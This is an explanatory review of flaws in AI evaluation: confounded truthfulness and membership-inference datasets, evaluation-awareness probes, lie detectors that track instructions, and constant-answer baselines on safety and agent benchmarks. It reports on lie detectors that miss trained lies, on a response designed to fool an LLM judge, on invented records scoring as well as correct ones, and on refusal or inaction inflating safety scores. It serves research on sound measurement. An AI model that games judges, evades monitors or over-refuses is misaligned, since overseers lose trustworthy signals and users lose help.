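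Training on a benchmark with such a cue is riskier than only testing on it. Namjoo and colleagues trained nine classifiers to recognise true statements, using text representations from existing language models, then tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs that reversed the usual style. The true answers were short and direct, while the false ones opened with a negation and included a hedge, as in a claim that begins "Nothing cleanses accumulated toxins like fresh juice".

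The classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B was right on 26.7% of these pairs after training on all of TruthfulQA, far below the 50% expected from guessing, and on 45.0% after training on TruthfulQA-476. Random subsets of the same size gave 24.2% on average, so the smaller amount of data does not explain the change. Five of the nine classifiers improved by a statistically significant amount, and none changed significantly on 131 ordinary factual questions. Some of the reversed answers are worded awkwardly enough to confuse a human reader, which may explain part of the low scores. The wording cannot explain the improvement, because the test sentences were the same after both kinds of training.

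## Detectors that learn where the data came from

The image-size rule worked on MSSBench because the safe and unsafe pictures came from different collections. Any detector can pick up this kind of source confound when researchers gather its positive and negative examples separately. The two collections will differ in date, layout, topic and other ways that nobody chose, and a classifier can score well just by telling them apart. These differences are harder to remove than a single habit of phrasing in a set of answers, because there may be hundreds of them.

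### Membership inference without the model

Membership inference means deciding whether a text was in a model's training data. It could help show that a company used copyrighted books, or that test questions leaked into training. Most methods, which researchers call attacks, rely on a model's tendency to assign higher probability to text from its training data than to new text.

The sound way to test an attack is to split a dataset at random, train a model on one part, and see whether the attack can tell the two parts apart. Outsiders can't do this with a model that a company has trained on undisclosed data, so they usually take members from sources the model probably used and non-members from elsewhere, often from newer texts.

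*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) examined eight datasets of this kind. Its blind baselines do not use the model, yet they beat the best published attack on all eight. The table shows the share of members detected at a fixed false-positive rate.

| Dataset | False alarms | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
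| WikiMIA (Wikipedia pages) | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg (old books) | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |

WikiMIA's members are pages about events from before 2017, and its non-members date from 2023 or later. A rule based only on the latest date in the text caught 52.3% of members, more than the best attack. A bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order, caught even more. On the arXiv papers, the baseline classified a paper as a member if everything it cited was from before 2022, and it produced no false positives.

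The Gutenberg dataset includes only books first published between 1850 and 1910, in an attempt to remove the date cue. But the non-members were added to the online library after February 2019, and at some point the library changed the links in its prefaces from ".htm" to ".html". A detector using only the words of the books, without the formatting, still identified 16.6% of members, nearly as many as the published attack.

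These comparisons were uneven because the word-based baselines trained on labelled members and non-members, while many attacks don't use such labels. Some margins were also tiny, such as 2.7% against 2.5% on papers from two consecutive months. The attacks may therefore still be useful, but the results show that a good score on these datasets is no evidence that a model reveals its training data.

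### What replaced the flawed datasets

Das and colleagues recommended random splits, such as the official test set of the Pile, a large public text collection. But Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CheckMIABench* that the developers of the Pythia models removed duplicates from the training part of the Pile and not from the test part, so the two parts differ. Another benchmark, MIMIR, removed test texts that overlapped with the training data, which changed only the non-members. A bag-of-words classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 on some of MIMIR's splits.

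*CheckMIABench* instead takes a saved copy of a model from the middle of training and treats the texts it has already seen as members and the texts it sees later as non-members. Developers shuffle the data before training, so both groups come from the same distribution. On the Pythia data, four blind classifiers had AUROCs between 0.490 and 0.505. Six published attacks on five Pythia models did about as well, with AUROCs between 0.487 and 0.513. The design works only for models whose developers publish the data, its order and the saved copies.

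Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, took a different approach for OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data. They matched members and non-members on text quality, date and word frequencies where possible, and excluded any non-member that shared 20% or more of its 13-token sequences with the training data. A bag-of-words classifier had an average AUROC of 0.50. This is partly because they chose the members to match the non-members' word frequencies, but it shows that the most obvious cue, a difference in word frequencies, is gone.

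Some real signal remained, with the best attacks averaging an AUROC of 0.68, where guessing scores 0.5. One of them was Zlib, a simple method that compares how poorly the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Zlib averaged 0.78 on data from the middle stage of training, where curated maths problems were especially easy to detect, but only 0.59 on the initial training data. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched members and non-members, AUROCs moved by as much as 0.42, more than twice the best attacks' 0.18 margin over guessing.

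Attacks that use more compute also have some success. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) trained many reference models to compare with the target, but its AUROCs stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. Membership inference on large models therefore seems possible but weak, far weaker than the older datasets suggested. *FiMMIA* (2025) checked recently proposed benchmarks for text and images and found that most have the same fault as the older datasets, with severe differences between members and non-members.

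### Does the model know it is a test, or does the prompt look like one?

A model might behave well only when it recognises a test, so researchers have looked for evaluation awareness in models' activations, usually with probes that separate test prompts from ordinary requests. The two nearly always come from different sources, with tests taken from benchmarks and requests from logs of real conversations.

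Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built such probes for Llama 3.3 70B. Each probe is a direction, calculated as the difference between the average activations for a "testing" context and for a "deployment" context. A prompt's score is how far its activations point in that direction. The probe they chose for later experiments had an AUROC of 0.816 on a set of test and deployment prompts, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for a random direction. They concluded from this comparison that the probe had learned meaningful features of evaluation awareness rather than spurious correlations.

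The length check rules out only length. A multiple-choice question and a request for help with an email can have the same number of words and still be easy to tell apart. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines the same set of prompts, in which the test items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment items are real user requests. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595, close to the earlier figure, but a bag-of-words classifier reached 0.993. Words such as "choice" and "choices" predicted a test item, while "write" and "message" predicted a real request.

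That 0.993 means that any direction related to format or source would score well. It does not prove that the probe relied on format, because the word classifier trained on labelled prompts from this set, whereas the probe's direction came from separate data.

The random control was also too easy to beat. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best of 80 layers using the same prompts on which they reported the 0.816, but tried the random direction only at the chosen layer. In a reanalysis of another group's probes, Noël picked the best layer for meaningless directions too. On the largest of four small models, the published probe had the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.69, while directions built with randomly flipped labels averaged 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt layout. The 0.816 is well above these scores, so part of it may be real, but it came from a much larger model and the results are not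 directly comparable.

Devbunova (*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, 2026) tested the format explanation by varying format and context separately. Devbunova trained one probe the usual way, on benchmark questions and user requests of matching length. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions, added free-form prompts from a test of dialogue reasoning, and trained a second probe on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

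| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form prompts from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's output tracked the format almost perfectly and did not vary with the context. Rewriting the requests in formal, academic language without changing their layout barely changed the output, so the probe was responding to the template rather than the tone.

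Devbunova treats the second probe as evidence that a probe can learn context once format stops predicting it, but this probe could instead have learned to recognise topics from ShareGPT, a collection of shared chatbot conversations. Both groups of deployment prompts came from ShareGPT and none of the evaluation prompts did, and rewriting the prompts would not remove those topics. The probe's perfect score on the dialogue prompts is suspicious because the opening line of an everyday conversation contains little to suggest a test. Testing the probe on prompts from collections absent from its training would help settle the question.

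### Holding out whole datasets

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran that kind of test on classifiers for malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and prompt injections. Developers usually pool several datasets, train on a random part and test on the rest, so both parts contain prompts from every source. Fomin pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, including a collection of company emails. A classifier can label prompts from those eleven datasets correctly just by recognising the source.

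Fomin compared the usual random splits with a stricter procedure, which trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the missing one, and repeats this for each dataset. These are the AUROCs of linear probes on four models:

| Model | Random splits | Whole datasets held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

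The probe ranks about one pair in 250 wrongly at an AUROC of 0.996, and about one in 11 at 0.912. The drop in accuracy ranged from 1.2 percentage points on one dataset to 25.4 on another.

A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from with 89.1% accuracy using activations, and with 96.6% accuracy using the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a few active features.

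However, recognising sources may not explain the whole drop. A held-out dataset can contain attacks unlike any in the training data, which would be harder to detect even for a detector that had learned nothing about sources. The held-out figure also combines scores from separately trained classifiers, and those scores may not be on quite the same scale. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim those features cause the gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing directions that identify the dataset, failed to close the gap. Whatever the cause, the held-out figure is the better guide to how a detector will do on prompts from a new source.

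### Lie detectors that track the instruction

Researchers often get examples of lying by telling a model to be dishonest, and examples of honesty by telling it to be honest. A probe trained on these examples may learn to detect the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested this by inserting replies that stated no answer and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions.

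von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar problem with role-play. They asked three models factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who would get the answer wrong, such as a flat-earther. In this first test, the system prompt, or system message, predicts the label perfectly. For a second test, they put both the true and the false answer after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer helped.

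A third test set truth against obedience. The model has to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the two possible replies are "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction. These are some of the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Probe's training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
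| Activations when the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe from von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC near zero means a probe ranks the answers almost perfectly in the wrong order. On the obedience test, the older probes mostly treated the disobedient answer as the lie, even when it was true. The only older probe that did well on this test scored 0.956, but it scored just 0.196 on the test with different prompts and 0.655 on the test with the same prompt.

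The new probe, a plain linear classifier, did well on every test. Much of its advantage comes from training examples in which the system prompt demands the wrong answer, so that a true answer is both disobedient and unlikely. Von Klinski and colleagues designed these examples to remove the problems they were testing for, and they say its perfect score on the obedience test is not very surprising. Its 0.976 on role-play is better evidence, because the training data contained no role-play. Across all three models, it scored at least 0.900 on the role-play tests. The researchers still expect it to have weaknesses they did not look for. On one model, the "did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all their tests for specific confounds but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same role-play prompt.

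Ordinary text can also set off a lie detector. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes models in human terms, reports that published probes often raised false alarms on harmless sarcasm and recitation.

### From one kind of lie to another

Liars' Bench is a 2025 benchmark with 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets that cover different kinds of lie. In one, a model has to convince the user of something false about itself. In another, it hides what it knows about the user's gender. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained six types of probe on other data and tested them on four of these datasets with Mistral Small 24B. The probes' average AUROCs ranged from 0.41 to 0.48, no better than guessing. A probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half averaged 0.93.

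The worst results came from a dataset in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Five of the six probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 there, so they ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) found that the likely reason is the wording. On Llama 3.3 70B, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, and checking whether a reply contains such a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. The high scores of probes trained within this dataset are therefore weak evidence that they detect lying.

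Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer", of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest on Llama. On these replies, their main directions, built from honest and deceptive role-play, did no better than random directions could. They also built a direction from the difference between questions a model can answer and questions nobody can answer, with the same denial after each. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials on two of the four models and narrowly on a third. The result is promising, but the lies and honest denials still answered different questions. When they set the threshold to flag 1% of honest replies in each dataset, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

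Choosing a probe to suit the kind of lie helps only to a degree. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. A standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers picked after seeing the test results, so 0.797 is an upper limit for this method. Probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

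In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), at the UK's AI Security Institute, studied lies that models learn in training. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the hidden belief appeared in the models' written reasoning, because a model that has come to believe a falsehood is not lying. They then compared four detectors on these models and on ordinary models prompted to lie.

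| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Answers to unrelated follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Language model that reads the reasoning | not listed | 0.82 |

Part of the fall comes from the thresholds. The instruction probe still had an AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies, so it ranked many of them correctly even though its cut-off failed. Training is not always the cause, either. The first two detectors also did poorly when Cooney and colleagues gave untrained models the gender secret in a prompt, but the "did you lie?" probe kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The model that read the reasoning did best partly because the experiment kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning.

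### Three controls

Matching formats removes the differences that researchers know about, as the shared role-play prompt and the identical denials did for lies. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that share a task and match in style, length and topic. The prompts in each pair differ only in the wording that suggests a test or real use. Noël's results suggest that one choice of wording is not enough. Across four models, the correlation between model size and evaluation awareness ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 over 36 framings of the same task text. Noël estimates that comparing models reliably would take at least nine framings.

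Holding out whole sources can expose differences that nobody thought to match. It requires a separate training run for each source, which takes minutes for a linear probe but could take a lot of compute for a large classifier. Fomin warns that this test will still overstate a detector's performance if the held-out source was built the same way as the others.

A blind baseline reported beside the probe should use the same training labels and split as the probe, and it should see every part of the example that the probe can use. Otherwise it can miss differences between members and non-members, as happened with LAION-MI, a membership dataset of captioned images. *FiMMIA* extracted visual features from the images and found the dataset mostly free of such differences. Das and colleagues had already found that the non-members' captions were machine translations and lacked certain characters. These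 differences were enough to catch 8.9% of members at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 2.5% for the best published attack.

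## Scores that a constant answer can earn

Unlike the word-counting classifiers that matched membership attacks, a constant baseline learns nothing from the data, so its score depends only on the scoring rule and the mix of items in the test.

### Always answering "unsafe"

Take a test in which a share p of the items are unsafe. A policy that flags every item has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 is:

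F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2p / (1 + p)

Flagging every item as unsafe earns an F1 of 0.18 when a tenth of the items are unsafe, 0.67 when half are, and 0.95 when nine tenths are. An F1 of 0.6 can therefore be strong on one dataset and worse than flagging everything on another. The share of items that should be flagged can vary widely even within one study. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) found hallucination rates that differed 37-fold between three subject areas. If the lowest rate were 2% and the highest 74%, flagging everything would earn an F1 of 0.04 in the first area and 0.85 in the second.

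In R-Judge, 52.7% of the 571 agent records are unsafe, so a constant policy of answering "unsafe" gets an F1 score of 1.054/1.527, or 0.690. The five models that Wang and colleagues found below this score got 0.30 to 0.57 because they missed too many unsafe records.

F1 barely separates o3-mini from the constant policy, although the two behave very differently. That model correctly cleared 97% of the harmless records, the highest share of any model in the comparison, but its F1 was 0.702, only 0.012 above the constant policy's. Its balanced accuracy of 0.76 implies that it caught about 55% of the unsafe records, or roughly 166 of 301, while raising about eight false alarms. The constant policy catches all 301 but raises 270 false alarms. Llama 3.1 8B behaved much like the constant policy, clearing only 4% of the harmless records, and its F1 also works out at about 0.70.

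Balanced accuracy separates these cases by averaging accuracy on the unsafe records with accuracy on the harmless ones. Always answering "unsafe" gets 1 on the unsafe records and 0 on the harmless ones, for an average of 0.5, and always answering "safe" gets the same average. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.52, well below o3-mini.

Missing a danger may be worse than raising a false alarm, but evaluators who use F1 cannot choose how much worse to count it. The F1 score for flagging everything depends on p, which reflects how the designers collected the records, not how harmful a mistake would be. A monitor that flags every action also does not help the person reviewing the flags.

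### Refusing everything

On a test that counts only harm, the best constant policy is to refuse every task. AgentHarm gives agents (models that act through software tools) harmful tasks with several steps. Wang and colleagues calculate its safety score as one minus the average share of the grading criteria that an agent meets. An agent that refuses every task therefore scores a perfect 1. So does an agent that attempts every task and fails at each step, because the score doesn't depend on why an agent didn't finish a task.

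Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *SafeAgent*, where they trained agents to avoid unsafe actions. Their main metric was the share of risky scenarios in which an agent did nothing unsafe. They point out that an agent that replied "Final Answer" to every request would score 100% and be useless. Their best trained agent scored only 78%. They therefore also checked by hand whether each agent had done what the user asked. The share of requests fulfilled rose for all four models they trained, from 40% to 92% for Llama 3.1 8B on one test set, so the agents had not become safer just by doing less.

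The general remedy is to add harmless requests and count over-refusals, where the model turns down something it should have helped with. Wang and colleagues name XSTest and OR-Bench as single-prompt tests of over-refusal. A typical example is a harmless request that contains an alarming word, such as how to kill a frozen computer process. Refusing everything earns the worst possible score on such requests.

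Reporting refusal rates for both harmful and harmless tasks can change how a result looks. In *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), GPT-5 refused 77.9% of harmful tasks and 8.3% of harmless ones in realistic scenarios. In idealized scenarios, it refused 91.5% and 18.3%. Judged only by the harmful tasks, the agent looks almost 14 points safer in the idealized scenarios. But the average of harmful tasks refused and harmless tasks accepted rises only from 85% to 87%, so most of the apparent difference comes from the agent refusing more tasks of both kinds.

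Newer agent benchmarks often include this pairing. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) sorts conclusive runs into safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion and over-refusal, and its results for 13 models were "not well described by a single scalar ranking". *EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) pairs tasks with safe versions that the agent may legitimately finish, and counts stopping on a safe version as a false abstention. It warns that an agent that always refuses can get the maximum score on one of its safety measures without completing any permitted task.

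A model can earn a good safety score without being overly cautious. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) compared 12 models on 2,688 test runs, using a judge model that scored task completion without seeing the safety verdict. Models with fewer unsafe runs tended to complete more tasks, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between the unsafe rate and the completion rate. If the safer models had mostly been refusing, the correlation would probably have been positive. Usefulness is hard to score, though, since two people labelling the same run agreed exactly on task progress only 76% of the time.

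Completion can't replace a safety score either. In *AgentS4D* (2026), 4,344 of 4,461 unsafe runs (97%) still completed the task.

### What a merged score hides

Many benchmark designers want a single number for ranking, but combining the two scores can undo the benefit of measuring both. Suppose one agent finishes all 100 tasks, 40 of them unsafely, while another finishes 60 safely and stops without doing harm on the other 40.

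| Agent | Safe runs | Completed runs | Average of the two | Both safe and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes everything | 60% | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Stops at 40 tasks | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Does nothing | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

The average gives the idle agent half marks. The joint score in the last column is better because it gives that agent zero, but neither score distinguishes the first agent from the second. That difference would matter a great deal to a hospital or a bank. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) uses a joint score of this kind and also reports task success without the safety requirement. With both numbers, a reader could tell these two agents apart.

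Grading instructions can also make the helpfulness score depend on safety. *LCO* (2026) uses a helpfulness rubric in which safety violations "severely reduce the helpfulness score", even if they improve performance on the task. A method that prevents violations will then tend to raise both scores, so the helpfulness score no longer independently measures whether the method made the agent less useful. An agent that does nothing should still get a low helpfulness score under this rubric, but a gain in safety could hide a moderate loss of usefulness.

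### Doing nothing on a task benchmark

An idle agent can also score well on tests of ability. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up or change records. The scorer mainly checks whether the database ends up in the right state. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these, the right outcome is an unchanged database, which an agent that never acts also produces.

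In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent returning empty responses passes 6% of the shop tasks and 38% of the airline tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks. They found a similar fault in WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites. Its judge model accepted an empty reply on tasks whose correct answer is "N/A".

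*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, found a slightly lower figure for the retail tasks. An empty trajectory, meaning a record with no actions, satisfies 5 of the 115 tasks, or 4.3%, while the earlier 6% corresponds to about seven. The audit counted tasks that require neither a database change nor any particular output, and a stricter rule about output may explain the difference. It did not cover the airline tasks, so it cannot confirm or correct the 38% figure for them.

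Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* lists agents built on o3 at 20%, GPT-4.1 at 16% and DeepSeek R1 at 10%, all well below what an idle agent would get. These agents aren't necessarily less useful than an idle one, since some of their passes may come from real bookings and changes, but the total score isn't enough to tell how many. Even the GPT-4o agent's 35% could in principle have come entirely from impossible requests.

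Impossible requests belong in a test of customer-service agents, because a good agent should recognise them. But the scorer gives an agent that says nothing the same credit as one that checks the rules and explains to the customer why the change isn't allowed. Requiring an explanation or scoring possible and impossible requests separately would fix this.

It is unclear whether anyone has fixed this completely. Sierra, the company that makes τ-bench, released a new version in March 2026. Its announcement, *𝜏³-Bench*, describes corrections to wrong expected actions and tighter scoring in the airline and retail tasks, but does not mention agents that pass by doing nothing. According to the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its version of τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, an airline task may also require the agent to make certain tool calls and give the customer certain information. An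 idle agent would fail any task with such a requirement. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps 26 of the original 50 tasks, but it drops the others for faults such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions, not because an idle agent could pass them. Measuring the idle agent's current score would require running it again on each version.

Zhang and colleagues found a worse case in a benchmark of their own. In ComtradeBench, an agent must collect trade records from an unreliable data service and submit a clean set. An empty file with a tidy log and well-formed metadata scored about 0.65 out of 1. A file of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct file, because the scorer checked the format and the agent's own description of its work instead of the records. When they scored submissions against the true records, both files got zero.

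### A constant answer designed to win

On benchmarks where a judge model compares answers, a constant answer can instead do well because the judge makes mistakes. AlpacaEval 2.0 gives a chatbot 805 instructions, and a version of GPT-4 chooses between each of its answers and one from a reference model. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that a single fixed response to all 805 instructions had a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's correction for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified chatbot at the time. The response answered none of the instructions, so the judge was badly wrong in most comparisons.

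Zheng and colleagues designed that response to exploit the judge. They had first tried plainer constant answers, including some that praised themselves, which won less than 1% of the time. Compared with τ-bench and its idle agent, AlpacaEval 2.0 did well, because an answer without content earned almost nothing unless someone designed it to deceive the judge.

The two kinds of constant answer therefore support different conclusions. When a naive constant answer scores well, every result on the test is in doubt, because systems that aren't trying to game the test can get the same unearned credit by accident. A high score for a designed answer shows that the judge can be manipulated, which matters most when someone has a reason to do so, as a company might if it wants a high place on a leaderboard. A model trained to please a judge could also find the same weakness without anyone intending it.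 But the designed answer's score does not show that the judge misranked ordinary chatbots that were trying to answer.

The 86.5% was also measured with only one judge model from 2023 and its instructions. Judges have improved since, but a more capable judge is not necessarily harder to deceive, so each new one needs its own test. In a 2025 checklist, Zhu and colleagues ask benchmark designers for evidence that a judge is accurate, consistent and in agreement with people, and for a design that resists adversarial inputs.

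### Floor scores worth publishing

A safety benchmark could report the scores of a few trivial policies alongside those of real models. For R-Judge, the trivial policies' scores can be calculated from p, the share of records that are unsafe. A policy that flags a random share q of the records has a precision of about p and a recall of about q, so its F1 is about 2pq/(p + q).

| Policy | Test and metric | Score |
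|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | R-Judge, F1 | 0.690 |
| Always "safe" | R-Judge, F1 | 0 |
| Random, with even odds | R-Judge, F1 | about 0.51 |
| Always refuse | Any paired test, refusals of harmful and harmless tasks | 100% and 100% |
| Do nothing | τ-bench airline, tasks passed | 38% |

Refusing and doing nothing need separate rows because a scorer may grade them differently. Both leave a database unchanged, but a judge that reads the conversation might give credit for a polite refusal and none for an empty reply. The random policy is especially useful for checking F1 because it scores well below the policy that flags everything, even though neither distinguishes safe from unsafe.

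None of these policies requires running the model under test. Zhang and colleagues audited three benchmarks in seconds without calling any model, although auditing a benchmark that uses a judge would still mean paying for the judge's verdicts. Their audit card for each benchmark has a row for the "null floor", the score of an empty submission. τ-bench gets a pass in that row because its scorer gives no credit for format alone, even though an empty trajectory passes five of its retail tasks. The row would be more informative if it showed 4.3% instead of a pass.

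## Sparse autoencoders against prompting, linear probes and random features

Methods that interpret a model's activations have no baseline as obvious as the do-nothing agent for τ-bench, because nobody has a list of the concepts a model really uses. Researchers have mostly judged sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the best-known of these methods, by indirect scores. Since 2025, several groups have compared SAEs with prompting, ordinary probes and partly random SAEs, and the simple alternatives have often done about as well or better.

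### From activations to features

At any one layer, Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, represents each token (a word or part of a word) as 2,304 numbers. Each number responds to many unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this is because the model stores far more concepts than it has numbers. It gives each concept its own direction in the space of activations and uses only a few directions at a time. An SAE is a network that tries to recover those directions, in two steps:

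code = f(W_enc × activations + b_enc)

reconstruction = W_dec × code + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, produces a code with one entry per feature. There may be 73,728 features, but the function f sets small and negative entries to zero, so only a hundred or so are active on any token. The second step, the decoder, rebuilds the activations by adding up the active features' directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss with two terms:

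loss = |activations − reconstruction|² + λ × (sum of the entries in the code)

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises heavy use of features. Suppose the activations are (3, 1) and two features point along the two axes. Using only the first feature, at strength 3, gives a squared error of 1 and entries that add up to 3. Using both gives no error, but the entries add up to 4. If λ is 0.1, the losses are 1.3 and 0.4, so training favours using both features. If λ is 2, the losses are 7 and 8, so training favours using only the first. Some newer SAEs drop the second term and keep only the largest entries.

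The features have no names because SAEs are trained without concept labels. To describe a feature, researchers usually show a language model the texts that activate it most and ask what they have in common. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the chatbot bring up the bridge in its answers. Safety researchers hoped to detect and suppress features for deception or dangerous knowledge in the same way. Such a detector would not need labelled examples of lies, which often contain source confounds.

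### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering on 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of SAE features, so each one had a feature that should match it. The other methods could learn each concept from 144 short texts, half of which expressed it.

One of these methods, difference-in-means, finds a direction by subtracting the model's average activations on texts without the concept from its average activations on texts with it. The evaluation-awareness probes also used a difference between two averages. Adding the direction to the model's activations steers the model.

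In the steering test, each method had to bring the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of them scores zero. The table shows averages over two layers of each model.

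| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen using the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words | 0.914 | not tested |

Much of the SAEs' poor detection score came from the automatic feature descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to pick the feature that best separated the two classes, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. They acknowledge that these descriptions tend to focus on particular words and miss more abstract meanings.

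The detection test also has a weakness, because a detector could score well partly by recognising which model wrote a text. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, and the Gemma model under test wrote the ordinary texts without it. The test included some harder negatives, in which GPT-4o mini used a related word in another sense, but a bag-of-words classifier still reached 0.914. The supervised methods' high scores may therefore overstate how well they detect concepts.

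The steering result is harder to dismiss, because prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAEs. The SAEs still steered better than the linear probe, which was one of the best detectors, and choosing the SAE feature with training texts did not improve steering. A direction that detects a concept therefore does not necessarily produce it when used for steering. Wu and colleagues' own method, ReFT-r1, learns a direction for detection and steering together. It scored 0.543 on steering, so changing activations can work much better than SAEs did here.

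### Better features or easier concepts?

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on poor feature descriptions. They replaced the descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". They counted a feature as predicting a tag for a post if the share of the post's tokens on which it was active exceeded a threshold. They scored every feature-tag pair with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is. They dropped rare tags, as well as features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best pairs.

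In AxBench, SAEs scored 0.191 and 0.140 at two layers of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.602 and 0.580 for LoRA. With the new pairs, features from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA reference, though not as well as prompting. An easier test cannot explain all of this improvement, because Jørgensen and Hansen got scores close to AxBench's low ones when they tested 100 random features with their original descriptions. The features their procedure selected also steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions. Some SAE features therefore steer well, which AxBench's average did not show.

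However, supervision changed what was being tested. In AxBench, each method has to produce a given concept. Jørgensen and Hansen started with thousands of features and kept the concepts that matched them best, so their result shows that an SAE has some good steering features, but not that it has one for the concept a researcher needs. For example, a good baseball feature doesn't help a safety team that wants to suppress deception.

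The comparison with LoRA is also uneven. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench and did not rerun it on their tags. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's concepts, which they suggest may be because the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags. They could have used the tagged posts to train LoRA or compute a difference-in-means direction, and these would be the natural comparisons for an SAE that used the same labels.

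Jørgensen and Hansen also say that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, whereas they chose one for each. But Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for every concept in AxBench, so this probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen did have more data for the choice, with 20 instructions per pair instead of 10.

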